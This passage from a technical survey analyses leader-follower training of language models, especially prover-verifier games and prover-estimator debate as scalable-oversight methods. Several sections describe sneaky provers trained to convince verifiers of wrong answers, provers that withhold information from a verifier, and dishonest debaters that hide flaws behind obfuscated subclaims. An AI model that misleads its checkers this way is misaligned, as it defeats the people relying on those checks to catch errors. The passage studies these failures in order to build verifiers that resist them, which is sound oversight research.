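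Formenti and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm converges to the unique equilibrium at a linear rate, and that the final policies converge, not just their average. Pásztor and colleagues had left convergence of the final policies open for their game, which is a special case. The proof depends on the same feature that removed the response term. The follower's target for each answer doesn't change as the leader learns, so the follower converges on its own and the leader's error shrinks after it. The proof also requires a separate adjustable probability for every possible answer, which a neural network doesn't have.

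Training two neural networks together was often unstable. The follower's learning rate was 2.5 times the leader's, and starting at that ratio could derail training even with a standard warm-up. Formenti and colleagues fixed this by starting both players at the same small rate and raising the leader's rate and the ratio together over the first 50 of 500 steps. This agrees with the earlier theory that a follower too fast for the step size overshoots, but they found the ratio by tuning.

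Training raised the share of comparisons above a high-disagreement threshold from 10% to 34%, and the share that both passed the threshold and contradicted the oracle from 4.4% to 9.6%. However, the untrained models made more errors overall, with 34% of their comparisons contradicting the oracle, against 19% for the trained pair. If a tenth of the untrained models' comparisons passed the threshold, as in the larger sample, roughly 44% of those flagged comparisons were errors, compared with 30% for the trained pair. The method therefore helps when generating text takes little compute and a developer needs many flagged comparisons, but a person labeling those comparisons would find errors less often than with the untrained models.

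Training the leader did help. A follower trained against a learning leader satisfied every instruction in 35% of IFEval prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed leader. Formenti and colleagues suggest that a fixed leader lets the follower exploit quirks of one set of answers and respond less well to the prompt. This experiment compares a learning leader with a fixed one, so it doesn't test whether the leader should anticipate the follower's learning.

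The five preference models stayed frozen throughout. Formenti and colleagues leave labelling the flagged comparisons and refitting the models on them to future work.

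## Language models: verifiers that lead and provers that follow

In prover-verifier training, the follower is the prover, a language model instead of a reward model, because in theory it is better for the verifier to commit first. Also according to the theory, if the wrong player uses a response term, training can fail to find a protocol that plain gradients would have found.

### Eight orders of play

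In the setup of Anil and colleagues, a verifier reads a prover's message and answers yes or no. The verifier should be complete, meaning that some prover can always get it to say yes when the correct answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can get it to say yes when the correct answer is no. The verifier minimizes the cross-entropy loss, and the prover minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes.

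The players can commit to their strategies together or in either order, and the problem can appear before, between or after those commitments, which gives eight games. The middle columns of the table show whether every sound and complete pair is an equilibrium of each game, and whether every equilibrium is sound and complete.

| Order of events | Good pair is always an equilibrium | Equilibrium is always good | What goes wrong |
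|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players together, problem | yes | no | verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | verifier hard-codes the answer |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | verifier hard-codes the answer |
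| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | verifier hard-codes the answer |
| Problem, both players together | no | no | verifier hard-codes the answer |

The last four games have little to do with ordinary training, in which the weights are fixed before the model receives a new problem. The third is the game with the deadlock described at the start. The remaining question is which player leads.

### Why a leading prover withholds information

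Suppose the answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages always reveal the answer, the best verifier gives yes a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, and the prover's loss is infinite. If every message is the same, the best verifier always gives yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A prover that leads therefore minimizes its loss by sending messages that carry no information about the answer.

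The result doesn't depend on this extreme case. When a verifier has fully adapted to a prover, its average probability of yes across all messages equals the true share of yes answers, whatever the prover sends. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is a convex function, so with the average fixed, the loss is lowest when the probability is the same for every message. The messages then give the verifier no information about the answer, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the prover's reward were the probability of yes itself, every way of writing messages would earn the same average reward, and a leading prover would still have no reason to inform the verifier.

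They also worked out the gradients for a small game. The prover sees a 0 (no) or a 1 (yes) and can send either that digit or a blank, but not the other digit. Let *a* be the probability that it sends the digit when the answer is yes, and *b* the probability that it does so when the answer is no. Suppose *a* = *b* = 0.5 and the verifier has already adapted, with slightly smoothed labels (a smoothing weight of 0.1). The verifier then accepts the digit 1 with probability 0.92, the digit 0 with probability 0.08 and a blank with probability 0.5.

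| Slope of the prover's loss | in *a* | in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Partial gradient | −0.61 | 1.79 |
| Total gradient, with the prover as leader | 0.23 | 0.96 |

Under the partial gradient, *a* rises, so the prover sends more proofs when the answer is yes. Under the total gradient, *a* falls, because a leading prover accounts for the verifier's response and sends fewer proofs. Each proof sent for a yes leaves one fewer yes among the blanks, which makes the verifier less likely to accept a blank. If *a* rises to 0.6, the probability of accepting a blank falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

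Anil and colleagues prove that the total gradient drives both *a* and *b* to zero from almost any starting point, and that partial gradients drive *a* to 1 when the verifier learns much faster than the prover. In a zero-sum game, the partial and total gradients agree when the follower learns fast. Here the players share an interest in the yes cases and the two gradients for *a* have opposite signs, so learning speed alone does not determine which equilibrium training finds.

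### Why a leading verifier checks properly

Suppose at least one of the verifier's possible rules is sound and complete. If the verifier commits to that rule, the prover can do no better than to send valid proofs, and the verifier's loss is zero. A verifier that puts any weight on a faulty rule has a positive loss once the prover has replied, so it could lower its loss by switching to the sound and complete one. So every equilibrium in which the verifier leads is sound and complete. Anil and colleagues show only that gradient training converges locally to such an equilibrium.

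Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for verifiers that judge whole solutions. The theorem requires that a solution that fits the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, always earns the prover more reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, the more convincing must earn more. The theorem also assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but a neural network can't represent every such function.

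The response term is zero at such an ideal equilibrium. The verifier's loss is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient in the prover's parameters is also zero, and the response term is a multiple of that gradient. Plain gradients and total gradients therefore share that resting point. The response term could still change the path training takes to it, and could change the resting point itself if no perfect verifier exists.

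### Verifiers that make mistakes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the theorem of Anil and colleagues no longer holds when the verifier makes mistakes, as real verifiers do. The paper uses the looser standard of interactive proofs from complexity theory. The verifier may wrongly reject a yes with probability up to one bound and wrongly accept a no with probability up to another, and the protocol is valid if the two bounds add up to less than 1. If the verifier could never wrongly accept, the protocol could handle only problems in NP, the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions. A verifier that asks several questions and tolerates some error can handle the larger class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

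Their counterexample has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the correct answer is yes for the odd ones. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and accepts 2 with probability 5/8. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones forms a valid protocol with this verifier. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because the prover would do better to send 2 for the input 2.

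Hammond and Adam-Day also claim the converse failure, that an equilibrium can be an invalid protocol. Their example contains a mistake, since the prover could get the input 3 accepted every time by sending 1 instead of 3. The general point holds without the example, because the training loss averages over problems. A verifier can therefore improve on common problems while becoming badly wrong on rare ones, whereas validity limits the error on every problem.

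Their repaired protocol lets the verifier question the prover over several turns and replaces the average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier minimises its worst error rate on any yes problem plus its worst on any no problem. The prover minimises the verifier's worst error rate on yes problems minus its worst on no problems. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, with these losses, a prover and verifier form a valid protocol if and only if they are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading. Because worst-case losses are hard to train on, Hammond and Adam-Day suggest either adding a third player that searches for hard problems or accepting the average loss where problems are regular enough.

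### A debate in which the prover must lead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order for a different game. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge. In the older, recursive form, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to attack. A dishonest debater could win by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody could find the false one.

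In the new protocol the prover still splits the claim, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each part. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover hides a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give all the parts low probabilities, and the prover can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

The prover has to lead for the proof to work. An honest prover wins against any estimator, however powerful, so it can safely commit first. The honest estimator must win using not much more computation than the prover, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by playing the prover against itself repeatedly, which requires the prover to be fixed already.

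This is consistent with the result on leading provers, where the danger was a verifier that adapts to whatever the prover reveals. In the debate, the rules for judging stay fixed while both debaters train, so the judge has in effect committed before either debater. The debate is also zero-sum, so a leading prover would need no response term against a fully trained estimator.

The guarantee for an honest prover applies only to arguments that don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. An earlier preprint defined this stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

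### Training with alternating updates

Anil and colleagues chose alternating updates over response gradients because they reasoned that every equilibrium with the verifier leading is also a Nash equilibrium in this game. They could therefore look for a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it was one with the verifier leading. For this test, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly to make the verifier accept.

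Their first task was the game with digits and blanks, with 16 possible messages. In the second, the verifier had to tell the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image but could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. On both tasks the frozen verifier accepted no false claim from a newly optimised prover. Its precision against optimised messages (the share of its yes answers that were right) was 1.0 on the first task and 0.99 on the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The image results are the best of four random seeds.

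In the first task, the verifier took five steps for each prover step, partly to stop it from ignoring the prover early on. The verifier, the intended leader, was therefore the faster learner, whereas the follower usually learns faster under timescale separation. The networks were small enough to train on a laptop, and a standard approximation passed gradients through the choice of message. A response term would have taken little computation here, but the experiments didn't include one.

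### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family and added 100,000 synthetic problems to their grade-school math set. In each round, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and the prover then trained against it with a small penalty for drifting from its starting point. Both models began every round from their initial weights, so only the store of past solutions carried over.

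The size of the verifier mattered. The table gives its pretraining computation as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier relative to prover | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Unstable training, weak provers and solutions that were hard to check |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸ (about 1/63) | Helpful provers improved, and later verifiers were harder to fool |
| 1 | Strong provers, hard-to-check solutions, and verifiers that grew no more robust |

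A very small verifier may be unable to check a solution at all. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, because they tuned the mixture of past solutions only at a ratio of 10⁻³.

To measure robustness, they trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds and counted the steps each attack needed. At a ratio of 10⁻², no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. At 10⁻³, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round. These attacks are far from exhaustive, but they used new provers, so the gain doesn't come from the helpful and sneaky roles sharing weights.

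They also collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions became harder for people to judge. The helpful prover's final solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. They were still less accurate than those of the prover trained for correctness alone, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee. The evidence that people also found sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds comes from a pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

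The most effective reward broke the conditions of the theorem. It gave a flat −1 to any solution that scored below average for its group, even one that fitted the prover's role. A reward closer to the theorem's conditions worked worse. With it, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier that learns these differences learns little about correctness. The theorem therefore gives limited support to the training recipe that worked.

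### Checking code

Hammond and Adam-Day write out the implicit update for a leading verifier, note that its inverse-Hessian product is intractable for a large prover, and give LOLA's correction as a substitute. They use neither in their experiments.

In their main experiment, a GPT-4o-mini verifier questioned a GPT-4o prover and then judged whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. They trained both models for eight rounds, each time from the original weights, on the conversations in which a model had earned a reward. This is weaker than training a prover to a best response, because each round only imitates past successes and the two models update together. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returns a tuned model but no gradients, so they could not include a response term.

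The question-and-answer protocol, with one or two provers, raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The other protocols helped less. This comparison overstates the benefit of the protocols, because the lone verifier learned only from its own correct guesses, which reinforced an early habit of rejecting nearly everything. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true labels, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose a great deal, while the effect on the protocols was small and mixed. The change did improve every protocol on the worst cases, measured by how often the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts at a program.

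### Separating the solver from the prover

In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried to remove the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job. They first train a solver only to answer correctly, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, must rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the true answer, writes convincing arguments for a wrong one. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier leads, the equilibria are the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is sound and complete.

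They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They followed the round schedule of Kirchner and colleagues, but gave each round's solutions twice the weight of the previous round's.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

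The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy almost had to match the solver's. The evidence that its solutions are easier to check is thin. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first, but Kim and Lee show only two rounds and ran no tests with people. They also note that their version of the ordinary game left no room for reasoning before the proof, which may explain part of its low score.

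Because the translators were trained through low-rank adapters of rank one, the vectors used to compute response terms would be small. If every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama-2-7B has such an adapter, the follower has about 2.5 million trainable weights, similar to the larger discriminators in the GAN experiments. The Hessian-vector products would still run through the whole model, and the noise from sampled text would remain.

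### No response term through the prover

Kirchner and colleagues, Hammond and Adam-Day, and Kim and Lee all prove theorems about a leading verifier, but none of them passes a response term through the prover during training. The closest experiments with language models also avoid the difficulty of doing so. Gauthier and colleagues pass the term through a reward model with one trainable layer, and Pásztor and colleagues study a game in which the term is zero.

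Two language-model roles can also be trained jointly with reinforcement learning without making either one the leader. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher that gathers evidence and a generator that answers from it. The searcher earns its reward only if the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't decline to answer, so each role affects the other's rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the pair averaged 42.3% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best earlier method they tested. But the two roles' goals mostly align, so this result is only weak evidence that leaderless training would work for a verifier facing a sneaky prover.

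### A best response without its derivative

Retraining the prover in every round gives the leader an approximation to the real best response φ*(θ), which most methods with a response term lack. After the prover has trained for thousands of steps against verifier θ, the developer can measure how well the verifier does against it without a Hessian, damping or a truncated series. Because the prover restarts from the same weights each round, the result also depends little on earlier verifiers.

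But this gives the leader's objective at only one value of θ, and computing the gradient requires knowing how the objective changes with θ. Two successive rounds give one difference, along whatever direction the verifier moved, so five rounds give four differences for a verifier that may have millions of parameters. The verifier's training doesn't use even these differences, because it treats the stored solutions as fixed data.

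Suppose a sneaky prover's wrong solutions all contain a visible arithmetic slip, and 80% also contain a telltale phrase. The verifier's score for a solution starts at 0 and drops by 1 for the slip and by 1 for the phrase. The prover's reward is the score minus a KL penalty with weight 0.25. The verifier's loss on a wrong solution is log(1 + e^score), and the example leaves out correct solutions. The verifier can double one of the two deductions.

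| Verifier's change | Loss on the stored solutions | Loss after the prover retrains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Phrase deduction from 1 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Slip deduction from 1 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On the stored solutions, heavier deductions for the phrase and for the slip both appear to help. After retraining, the heavier deduction for the phrase nearly doubles the loss, because 93% of the wrong solutions now omit the phrase. The heavier deduction for the slip lowers the scores of both kinds of solution equally, so the prover has no reason to change. The covariance formula for a penalised follower predicts this difference before retraining. For the phrase, the partial gradient is −0.10 and the response term is +0.12, so the total gradient is slightly positive and a leading verifier would not raise the deduction. For the slip, the response term is zero.

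In the training schedule of Kirchner and colleagues, the correction comes one round late, when the next verifier trains on data that include solutions without the phrase and learns to rely more on the slip. The leader therefore loses time, among other things, and each lost round requires another full training run of the prover.

The loss can also be permanent. In the inspection game introduced earlier, the verifier averages −0.2 if it commits first and −1.2 if both players choose at once. Suppose instead that each round's verifier picks whichever of checking and skimming would have done better against all past provers, and the prover then replies to that choice. When fewer than one in five past provers bluffed, the verifier skims, the prover bluffs and the verifier gets −6. Otherwise the verifier checks, the prover works honestly and the verifier gets −1. Over time the prover bluffs in one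 round in five, so the verifier averages −2. This is worse than the −1.2 it gets when both choose at once, because the prover replies to the current verifier while the verifier replies only to past provers.

The inspection game probably exaggerates the problem for language models. It penalizes the verifier for checking, while the loss used by Kirchner and colleagues does not. A small verifier does have limited capacity, though, so the more it uses on one kind of error, the less it has for others. Their later verifiers also became harder to fool instead of cycling.

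A response term also wouldn't help if the verifier ignores the prover's text entirely. The verifier's loss then has no slope in the prover's parameters, so the response term is zero and the deadlock remains. These groups avoid the deadlock more simply, by starting from provers whose messages already carry information. Anil and colleagues sometimes pretrain the prover to solve the task, and Kirchner and colleagues begin with a model that already solves many of the problems.

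Training in rounds already produces most of what the covariance formula needs, namely a prover trained for a long time with a KL penalty and many solutions with verifier scores. But Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty, which would make the formula's estimate noisy and reliable only for tiny changes to the verifier. They also stopped some rounds early, once the sneaky solutions scored as well as the helpful ones, so in those rounds the prover had not reached the optimum the formula assumes.
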